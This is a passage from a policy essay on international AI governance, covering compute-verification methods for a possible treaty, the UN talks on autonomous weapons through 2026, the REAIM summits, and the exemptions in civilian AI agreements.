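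Foster expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, and thought intelligence might explain as many as half. Suppose that 25 remained, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. With seven inspections, each test would have a 28% chance of being visited, and the chance of visiting at least one of the five would be 84%. With three inspections, those figures would be 12% and 50%. Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they could also have visited the site of a test and found nothing.

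This arithmetic cannot show which number was right. Foster's staff believed the Soviet Union could hide one test or perhaps a few, but not a series large enough to matter. The CIA director, John McCone, believed it could hide a useful series by spreading the tests over several regions. Some explosions would also have been too small to detect, and extra inspections would not have helped with those. Foster put the detection limit at one kiloton in granite and ten to twenty kilotons in tuff, a softer volcanic rock.

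Khrushchev's figure had even less to do with seismology. He told Kennedy that inspection "is not necessary" and that he had offered it only for the sake of agreement. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador in Moscow thought Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In April a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described an Anglo-American offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his consent to any inspections. The three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

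Daley draws on this episode to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Science limits the choices, since instruments miss things and false alarms have a measurable rate, but somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. Opponents can also use real technical doubts to block a treaty. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters pointed out how hard such a cavity would be to dig. A compute limit would start the same argument over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, how soon, and with what probability.

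### What inspectors could check in a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with 18 experts, gives the most detailed account of inspection methods. According to the paper, inspectors would have to confirm both that a state's chips did the work it declared and that the state has no undeclared data centres or scattered collections of chips doing something else.

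| Check | What it could show | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a state has and where they are | How fast it could mobilise compute, and where it is short | Counting is simple, but finding unlisted chips depends on intelligence and informants |
| Data-centre visit | Whether the listed chips are there and how they connect | Bottlenecks, and which sites do military work | Familiar from arms control, but says little about what the chips compute |
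| Records of chip use | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' capacity | When a lab runs experiments, and how it trains | Research: reliable tests for false records do not exist yet |
| Hardware that attests to its own workload | Which program and model the chips ran | Ideally only the answer, but a flaw could expose much more | Some parts are in commercial use, but not secure enough against a determined state |

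Inspectors can compare an operator's records with the amount of computing its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days they can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the records account for only 2.5 × 10^25, the operator has to show that the chips were idle for the remaining 10^25 or explain what they did. Power meters could help establish whether the chips were busy. Inspectors could also test whether the records are accurate by rerunning selected parts of a declared job on machines that both sides trust and checking that the results match.

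Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Features built into the chips could record what they do, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state that cheated would have to evade several at once.

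The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every engineering problem they identified, but in July 2025 many of the devices did not exist and others had not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

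### A cap that stops catching what it was meant to catch

All of these methods are designed for training that uses thousands of chips for months. Suppose a treaty requires inspection of any run above 10^26 operations, and better training methods make each operation six times as productive every year. After two years, a developer needs 36 times fewer operations for the same result, so a run of about 2.8 × 10^24 produces what took 10^26 at the start. With the chips from the audit example, the change looks like this:

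| Years after signing | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 800 |

Faster chips would reduce the last column further. A limit that stayed at 10^26 would not cover these runs, but if negotiators lowered it to include them, inspectors would have to look for runs on hundreds of chips, which many more companies and universities can carry out. Inspectors would then need access to many more buildings and would see many more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

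Setting the new limit would require sensitive information. The labs with the best training methods know the most about how quickly efficiency is improving. If the leader disclosed its own rate of improvement, it would tell the follower how much there was to learn. If it kept the rate secret, the follower could reasonably suspect that the limit was too high.

The problem is milder if states want only warning. Daley's main example is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a threshold and allow it to be monitored, without capping what either may build. The threshold could stay near the size of the largest runs at the time. It would still miss some progress, because reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer a question.

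### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that inspection can itself disadvantage a state by revealing more than the treaty requires. Software that detects a forbidden training run in chip records can also uncover information unrelated to compliance. Regular reports may reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and gaps in them may show how reliable a country's chips are. An analyst who combines the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers could estimate when the next model is due. The inspected state must also worry about what a rival's future AI will extract from records already handed over.

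A government with this fear will give inspectors less data, which leaves the other country less sure that it is complying. Treaty opponents there then demand more proof, which requires the access that caused the fear.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the amount of access needed to deter cheating and the amount that does harm. Suppose that inspectors need 40 hours of detailed chip records a month and the inspected state can safely give 60. Better software might cut the need to 20 hours but make anything over 15 dangerous, which would leave no amount that both sides could accept. If the safe amount fell only to 50, the room for agreement would grow from 20 hours to 30. Daley does not measure which effect is larger, so his argument shows that better analysis could prevent a deal, but not that it tends to.

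Coe and Vaynman suspect, however, that better surveillance, including by satellite, is one reason why states signed more arms control agreements in the later twentieth century. A satellite takes pictures whether or not the other side consents, so a treaty that relies on satellites exposes little that was still secret. The records in Daley's example, by contrast, would reach a rival only because of the treaty. AI that made better use of public information and ordinary intelligence gathering could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if it also made governments less willing to hand over data.

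The main technical reply to Daley is to stop inspectors from seeing the data. Baker and colleagues propose that devices both sides have vetted collect the records, and that software analyse them confidentially, possibly on small clusters that both sides can physically guard. The inspecting state would receive only the result, not the model, the training data or the code. Cryptographers have a related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant did something similar with much simpler equipment.

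If inspection checks only whether a state has broken a limit, a compliant state sends the same answer every day, and a rival learns almost nothing else from it. An agreement to declare large runs, like Daley's, reveals their schedule by design, and cryptography cannot hide it. In either case, somebody has to trust the equipment. A government that suspects a rival's inspectors of spying will also suspect a rival's chips, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of building checks into chips. Neutral inspectors are also hard to trust, since the CIA infiltrated the international teams in Iraq.

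Daley accepts part of this reply. He wants any monitoring system to be "filterable", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can audit what left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it a conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state. Even with a zero-knowledge proof, Washington and Beijing would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, so they would still argue over whether to have three inspections or seven.

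### Who has more to lose from openness?

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to harm a closed state more than an open one. An inspector learns little that isn't already public in a country where the press is free and private firms own the sites. The same visit might reveal the state of the economy, corruption or disloyal officers in a country where the government controls the news and the armed forces run the facilities. This fits the Cold War, when the United States generally pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

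China would have similar reasons to resist a count of its chips. American data centres belong largely to companies that investors and journalists follow closely, so Beijing would learn less from a count there than Washington would learn from a count in China. A count in China might reveal that the country had fewer working chips than its rivals assumed, which was roughly Britain's fear in 1932. Or it might reveal more chips than American export controls should have allowed, and help Washington find out how China got them. A rival could also use a list of Chinese data centres that do military work to choose targets.

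The leader's most valuable secrets are its models and training methods. If inspectors from the follower learned those methods, the follower could close part of the gap without breaking any rule. Such a leak would be very damaging if, as Gan assumes, the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. The United States would therefore have more to fear from detailed records of what its chips were doing, while China would have more to fear from inventories and visits, so each would probably recommend the checks that were harder on the other.

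A delay in developing the technical methods would also affect the two sides unequally. Until the devices work, checks would depend largely on whistleblowers, who are safer in the United States than in China. China would then be more likely to learn of an American violation than the United States would be to learn of a Chinese one, unless American intelligence agencies could make up the difference.

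## What happened when states tried to agree rules on military AI?

States have tried to write rules for military AI mainly in two forums, and neither effort has got far enough for them to argue about inspections. In Geneva, the parties to an older weapons treaty have been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years. Since 2023, governments have also met at the REAIM summits to endorse statements about military AI in general.

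### Thirteen years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that injure people excessively or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It works through protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and they have not restricted a new kind of weapon since they adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers in 1995.

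The parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts two years later. Its members disagreed about its goal. In 2021 an American official said in Geneva that the United States wanted a non-binding code of conduct, as Common Dreams (2021) reported. In early 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty like those on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States prepared to respond with a detailed plan for voluntary restraint, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

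Later that year the parties asked the experts to agree on "elements of an instrument" without saying whether the instrument would be binding. This kept every party in the talks, because a government that opposed a treaty could help write the text without giving up its position. The US government told the UN in 2024 that this mandate clearly pointed towards producing an instrument, which could still mean a set of guidelines.

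The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine transcript of a meeting held the following week, gives the chair's summary. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires human judgement and control. It also lists ways to reduce risks and deals with responsibility when something goes wrong.

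States made concessions to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them that week to adopt the existing draft or a stronger one. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still welcomed the result as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Which weapons would a treaty ban?

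Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ban would cover weapons that no commander could use lawfully, for instance because nobody can predict what they will hit. Armies could keep the rest, subject to limits such as the kind of target and the area and length of an attack. The Dutch government supported this split in 2023. Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November 2026 conference, described the next two years' work in similar terms, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

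The disagreement is about how much the ban would add to existing law. International humanitarian law, which governs how states fight wars, already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A treaty that banned only those weapons would mostly repeat that law. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Under the Red Cross proposal, an army could keep a weapon that circles over a battlefield and dives at any enemy radar it detects, as long as the army observed limits on its use. It would have to give up a weapon that targets infantry, even if the software became better than a tired soldier at recognising civilians. An army short of infantry might need the second weapon more than other armies would.

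### How one delegation held up 127 others

In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. About three weeks later, the parties to the convention met in Geneva for their five-yearly review conference to decide whether to open such negotiations.

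Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning because it objected to how observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, took part in the debates. It had already told a preparatory meeting in September that observers had made "politicized" accusations against member states in 2022 and 2023, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid hearing about its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. No other state backed its demand that observers wait until the end of a session to speak, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

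The dispute pushed most of the week's talks behind closed doors. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by Head Topics, describes a draft that would have started negotiations on a framework protocol. The protocol would mainly have set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with new rules "where appropriate". A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. On the last night, a short break turned into a separate meeting as delegates gathered around Russia's representative.

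Delegations agreed on a mandate shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. It uses "develop" because some of them would not accept "negotiate". According to Anews, the experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They must also decide by consensus.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are defensible. The experts' task has changed from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself, which is some progress. But a state that dislikes the result in 2028 can reject the text, its legal form, or both. Disagreements over procedure have also kept the parties from getting much done. At their annual meeting in 2025, they skipped the general debate and finished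 in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that abuse the consensus rule. That fairly describes Russia's conduct on the first day, but it may understate the role of other governments. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that nobody was innocent and hinted that other countries were behind Russia. A government that dislikes a treaty has no reason to object in public if another government will do so first.

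### What each state wanted, and what it stood to lose

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. The October resolution won 163 votes. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 states spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiations on a binding agreement.

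Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. It also said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in this forum, which gives it a reason to oppose moving the talks. Military need explains only part of its resistance, since it has more soldiers than Ukraine and would lose less from a ban. Another reason may be that Russia cannot buy the best AI chips. It can still compete in cheap drones with simple software, and a ban would restrict those without affecting America's lead in large models.

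The **United States** voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against the one in 2026. In Geneva it proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. That timetable would suit a country that hopes to offset China's numbers near Taiwan with thousands of autonomous systems, because it could field them before the guidelines were finished. American diplomats were still more flexible than Russian ones. Participants credited them with seeking wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. The Americans also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of such weapons that week.

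**China's** position is harder to determine. It abstained in October, and in September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, describes China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China's own proposal helps to explain how it can sound favourable without giving up much. In a 2022 working paper, it defined the weapons that states should ban by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things their makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, an off switch would be enough to keep it legal, so China could sign such a treaty and carry on with its drone swarms.

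**Israel** opposed binding rules and voted against the October resolution. This position fits a country with a small population, hostile neighbours and an arms industry that since the 1990s has sold munitions that find enemy radars by themselves. Israel also stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

**India** was one of four states to vote against the 2023 resolution, with Russia, Belarus and Mali, but it did not vote against in 2026. It has argued that the subject belongs in the Geneva talks, where decisions need consensus and any party can block them. India has long-running border disputes with both China and Pakistan, and China's drone industry is far larger than its own. The worst outcome for India would be a treaty that bound it and left China free, and in Geneva it could block such a treaty.

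Antena 3 includes Ukraine among the states that backed or were open to a protocol, although Ukraine would probably lose more from a ban than any other state. But a protocol agreed by consensus would need Russia's approval, so Ukraine could support one knowing that Russia would either accept the same text or block it. Supporting the talks also pleases European governments that supply Ukraine with weapons and money. Ukraine would probably view a treaty that Russia could ignore very differently.

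The treaty's sponsors risk less because Austria, Brazil and New Zealand are at peace and none of them has a neighbour likely to invade. They were asking others to make a larger sacrifice than their own, though that does not make their humanitarian arguments insincere or wrong.

Press reports conflict on what France and Germany wanted. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Antena 3 lists both, along with Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, among the arms-producing states that preferred a non-binding agreement. In its September statement, Britain asked for a way forward with "broad support" and did not mention a treaty, which fits Antena 3's account better.

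### Three summits, and fewer signatures at the last

A ban on autonomous weapons would exclude much of military AI, including software that suggests targets for people to approve. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation which found that the likely cause was old data in the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, Maven, which still listed the school as a military compound. Humans were still part of the decision, so a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would probably not have applied to the strike.

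The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to discuss this wider range of uses. Eighty national delegations came to the first one, in The Hague in February 2023. The resulting Call to Action, REAIM (2023), asks states to draw up national strategies, share good practice and keep humans responsible for decisions, but it bans nothing. In one paragraph it warns both that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage" and that adopting it too early may cause accidental harm, so a defence ministry could cite that paragraph to support almost any pace of adoption.

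China endorsed that text, although some later press reports suggest otherwise, including the Reuters article on the 2026 summit that Dawn carried. *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a letter to parliament from the Dutch government, which hosted the summit, names the United States and China among the states that joined and refers readers to the official list. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

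| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, 45 on Spain's later list | No | No | No |

The United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Like the Call to Action, it is not binding, but it is more specific. States that endorse it say they will review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, test them thoroughly, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

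The declaration closely resembles policies the Pentagon already had, so the United States could endorse all of it without changing much, while others had to catch up with American practice. China proposed working through the UN instead, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The two governments were arguing about who would write the first draft as well as what it should contain. The declaration also has practical uses for American allies. The Dutch defence ministry describes it as a way to share knowledge and find opportunities for cooperation.

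In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, according to the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025). The blueprint went into more detail on the reliability of AI systems and on human involvement in autonomous functions. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint. When reporters asked why, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman gave no reason and pointed to Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Fox News (2024). The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that "we will never have the whole world on board", according to DW.

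By the A Coruña summit, the United States had dropped out too. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. RSIS mentions American talk of annexing Greenland, which had alarmed Europeans in the weeks before it. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

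Some of the more ambitious ideas were dropped before states were asked to sign. An expert commission launched by the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It had also proposed a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of specialists to share expertise. RSIS points out that the final text contains none of these. No nuclear-armed state would have welcomed the binding agreement, and the forum and network would have cost money.

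Brekelmans told Reuters in A Coruña that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. He said Russia and China were moving fast, which made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. His own government was doing both, and had told parliament two months earlier that the Netherlands must not fall behind in the competition for AI capabilities.

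The comparison fits the Geneva talks better than the summit where he made it. Endorsing the A Coruña declaration would put a state at almost no military disadvantage, even if its rivals refused, because the declaration isn't binding and lets each state decide what to disclose. A government that signed it could still order more autonomous drones. If military disadvantage were the only consideration, the United States and China could both have signed. Their refusal makes more sense if they were worried about later agreements that might build on this one, or if they didn't want to do the hosts a favour. The American complaint in 2025 that a mild UN resolution could be a first step towards global governance supports the first explanation.

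The list of endorsers published by the Spanish Foreign Ministry includes Ukraine but not Russia, and Pakistan but not India. Israel did not endorse the declaration either, nor did Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, four states on NATO's eastern edge. All four were then leaving, or had just left, the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines.

### Could the willing go ahead without the great powers?

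States that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could start negotiations without waiting for Russia, either through a vote in the General Assembly or at a conference of their own, as states did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2007. Wan and colleagues favour this route. They accept that the largest military powers would stay out at first, but argue that standards tend to spread once they exist.

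There is some evidence for this. The United States never joined either ban, but Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, and in 2022 the government said it would follow most of the landmine ban's rules outside the Korean peninsula. Both treaties also forbid their members to help anyone else do what they prohibit. A similar rule in a treaty on autonomous weapons could stop companies in member states from supplying software or sensors for banned weapons to armies outside it. That might matter a good deal if Germany, Japan or the Netherlands joined, though many drones use commercial parts that anyone can buy.

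Then the war in Ukraine put the standards under strain. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that year that they were leaving the landmine ban, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia. Mines can slow an invading army along a border that a small state has too few soldiers to guard, and Russia, which never joined the ban, was laying them in enormous numbers in Ukraine.

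Ukraine was in a worse position. It had joined the ban long before the invasion, and a member that is at war when it gives notice cannot leave until the fighting ends. By July 2025, Ukraine had been legally bound for more than three years of war to do without a weapon that Russia used freely. That month it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension.

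The withdrawals from the landmine ban show that the burden of a treaty without the great powers falls mainly on members that border one. Finland, which has a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, gave up a weapon its army wanted back, while Costa Rica gives up very little by renouncing mines. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the ban, and most of the treaty's more than 160 members have no plans to leave. Critics therefore overstate the case somewhat when they take the withdrawals as proof that such treaties bind only the willing, and only until they need the weapon.

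This burden would probably be heavier for autonomous weapons. Many armies saw landmines as a secondary weapon by 1997, whereas autonomous drones are becoming more useful every year. States on Russia's border have just left the landmine treaty and would have little reason to join a similar one. South Korea and Japan would have similar doubts because of North Korea and China. The first members would therefore mostly be states that did not expect to need the weapons, and the treaty would at first do little to change how the next large war is fought.

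Members would also find it hard to check each other's software. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight of any kind. The number of new agreements with independent inspection fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s.

One possible answer is to let members use a banned weapon against states that have not accepted the ban. Several countries reserved that right when they joined the 1925 protocol on poison gas. The landmine ban allows no such reservations. If it did, Finland might have stayed in, but it would have kept the mines that the treaty was meant to abolish. The same clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would let Poland prepare them for use against Russia if Russia did not join, and Poland would have to develop and stockpile them in peacetime to be ready.

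The Dutch government prefers to keep the states that build or use these weapons in the talks, which in practice means staying in Geneva and accepting their veto. The states that called for a binding treaty will have to decide by 2028 whether they still agree with that approach. If they leave, they could probably have a strong text within a year or two, but their rivals might not sign it. Ukraine has already been in that position, complying with a treaty that Russia never signed.

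## What did civilian AI agreements leave out to win signatures?

Israel and the United States signed the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Signing did not restrict their armed forces, because the treaty does not apply to national defence. But Israel did not endorse the A Coruña declaration on military AI, and in October 2026 it voted against negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

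The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Governments have also tried to govern civilian AI through two UN bodies, a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and a new organisation in Shanghai. The table shows where each stood in late 2026.

| Attempt | Who takes part | Legal force | Main duty | Left out | Status |
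|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Convention | 21 signatories, with the US but not China or Russia | Binding once in force | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Defence, national security, most unreleased research | Not in force; only the EU has ratified |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | None | Report on the evidence each year | Policy recommendations | First report out; three-year mandate |
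| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | None beyond discussion | Military AI | One more session planned, in May 2027 |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 29 signatories, with the US and China | Political | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Limits on any system | Later summits moved away from safety |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | 11 signatories, mostly Western | Political | Cooperate on safe and inclusive AI | Limits on any system | Statement only |
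| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 signatories, with China but not the US or UK | Political | Widen access to AI | Limits on any system | Statement only |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | 91 endorsers, with the US, China and Russia | Political | "Take note" of voluntary schemes | Limits, human rights, any mention of risk | Statement only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, with China and Russia but not the US | Treaty creating an organisation | Promote cooperation | Limits, as far as its announced aims go | Signed in July 2026 |

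### What the exemptions cover

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires public authorities to keep their AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But under Article 3, "a Party shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and matters relating to national defence are outside the Convention's scope. The article also exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy.

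These clauses exclude from the Convention most of what rivals fear from each other. If a government secretly trained a model to break into foreign networks, all three clauses could exempt it. The Convention would still cover the same government's use of AI to assess welfare claims, but rivals don't worry about that use.

The EU's AI Act, which binds 27 member states, has a similar exclusion. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". One of the act's recitals, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, widens the exclusion to systems first sold to civilians. If an army uses such a system, its use falls outside the act even if nobody has modified the system, while civilian use remains covered.

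Negotiators added this exclusion in the final stages of the talks, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog. According to the same analysis, national security is hard to tell apart from public security, which is ordinary police work. Face recognition at a railway station could fall under either, depending on who runs it and why.

Some of these gaps predate the negotiations. In its explanatory report on the Convention, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the defence clause to its own founding statute, which excludes defence from its work. The EU's treaties likewise leave national security to each member state, according to an EU decision reproduced by EU Monitor. But the Council also accepts in its report that many human rights treaties cover national security, including the European Convention on Human Rights. The drafters could have covered it too but chose not to. Exempt activities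 must still respect international law, but states already had that duty.

The duties that remain in the Convention are light. The drafters did not intend to create any new human rights obligations, and states can meet many of their duties with laws they already have. Each party can also choose whether to apply the Convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told SecurityWeek that the Convention was so "fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce it effectively.

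American policy in 2026 shows how much a government could do without breaking the Convention. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Three days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. If the United States ratified the Convention, the memorandum would mostly fall under the security exemptions, and the voluntary scheme could count as an appropriate measure.

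Even so, governments have been slow to ratify the Convention. By late October 2026 only the EU had done so, according to the Dutch treaty database on Overheid.nl (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member.

China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The military exemptions would protect China as well as they protect the United States, so it probably objects to something else. The convention requires measures to protect judicial independence and the separation of powers, which a one-party state could hardly promise. The Council also invited non-European states to the negotiations only if they shared its "values and aims". Leaving out defence made the treaty easier for the negotiating states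 to accept, but it was not enough to bring in every state.

### Who signed at Paris and New Delhi?

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 dealt with the safety of frontier AI. Britain limited attendance to 100 people from about 30 countries, and the summit's declaration warned of catastrophic harm. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, that declaration had 29 signatories, and the one from Seoul six months later had 11. AI companies also made safety commitments in Seoul, and many had complied by the time of the Paris summit.

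France hosted the February 2025 AI summit, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and changed its main subject from safety to innovation and access. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain complained that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Law Gazette noted that Washington gave no official reason for not signing, but CSIS reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation.

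RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that other governments in the Bletchley process also refused to sign in Paris. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines signed at Bletchley but are not on the list of Paris signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

The New Delhi declaration came out on 21 February 2026, a day later than expected, Fortune (2026) reported. This time the United States and Britain endorsed it, along with China and Russia. At first count, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. Three more countries joined within days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan were not listed, but that does not prove they refused.

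Differences between the two texts suggest why the United States changed its mind. The Paris statement called for AI that is "human rights based", discussed its energy use, and reaffirmed a commitment to set up the UN's panel and dialogue. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) keeps a passage on energy efficiency but does not mention human rights, the UN or risk. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in most sections the endorsers only "take note of" a scheme, without promising to join it.

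Britain's change of mind is harder to explain. The New Delhi text says less about governance than the Paris one and nothing about national security, so both of Britain's objections applied more strongly to it. After Paris, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had said it was difficult to tell what the government disagreed with. Perhaps the government did not want to sign without the United States, though it did not give that reason.

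Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did the United States and Iran. It placed no restrictions on targeting software like Maven, which probably contributed to the strike on the Minab school a week later.

### What do states without a frontier lab want?

Rivals argue about how much each should give up for an agreement to be fair. Most states have no frontier lab and little to give up, and their complaint is different. In *A summer of AI summits*, Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 UN members.

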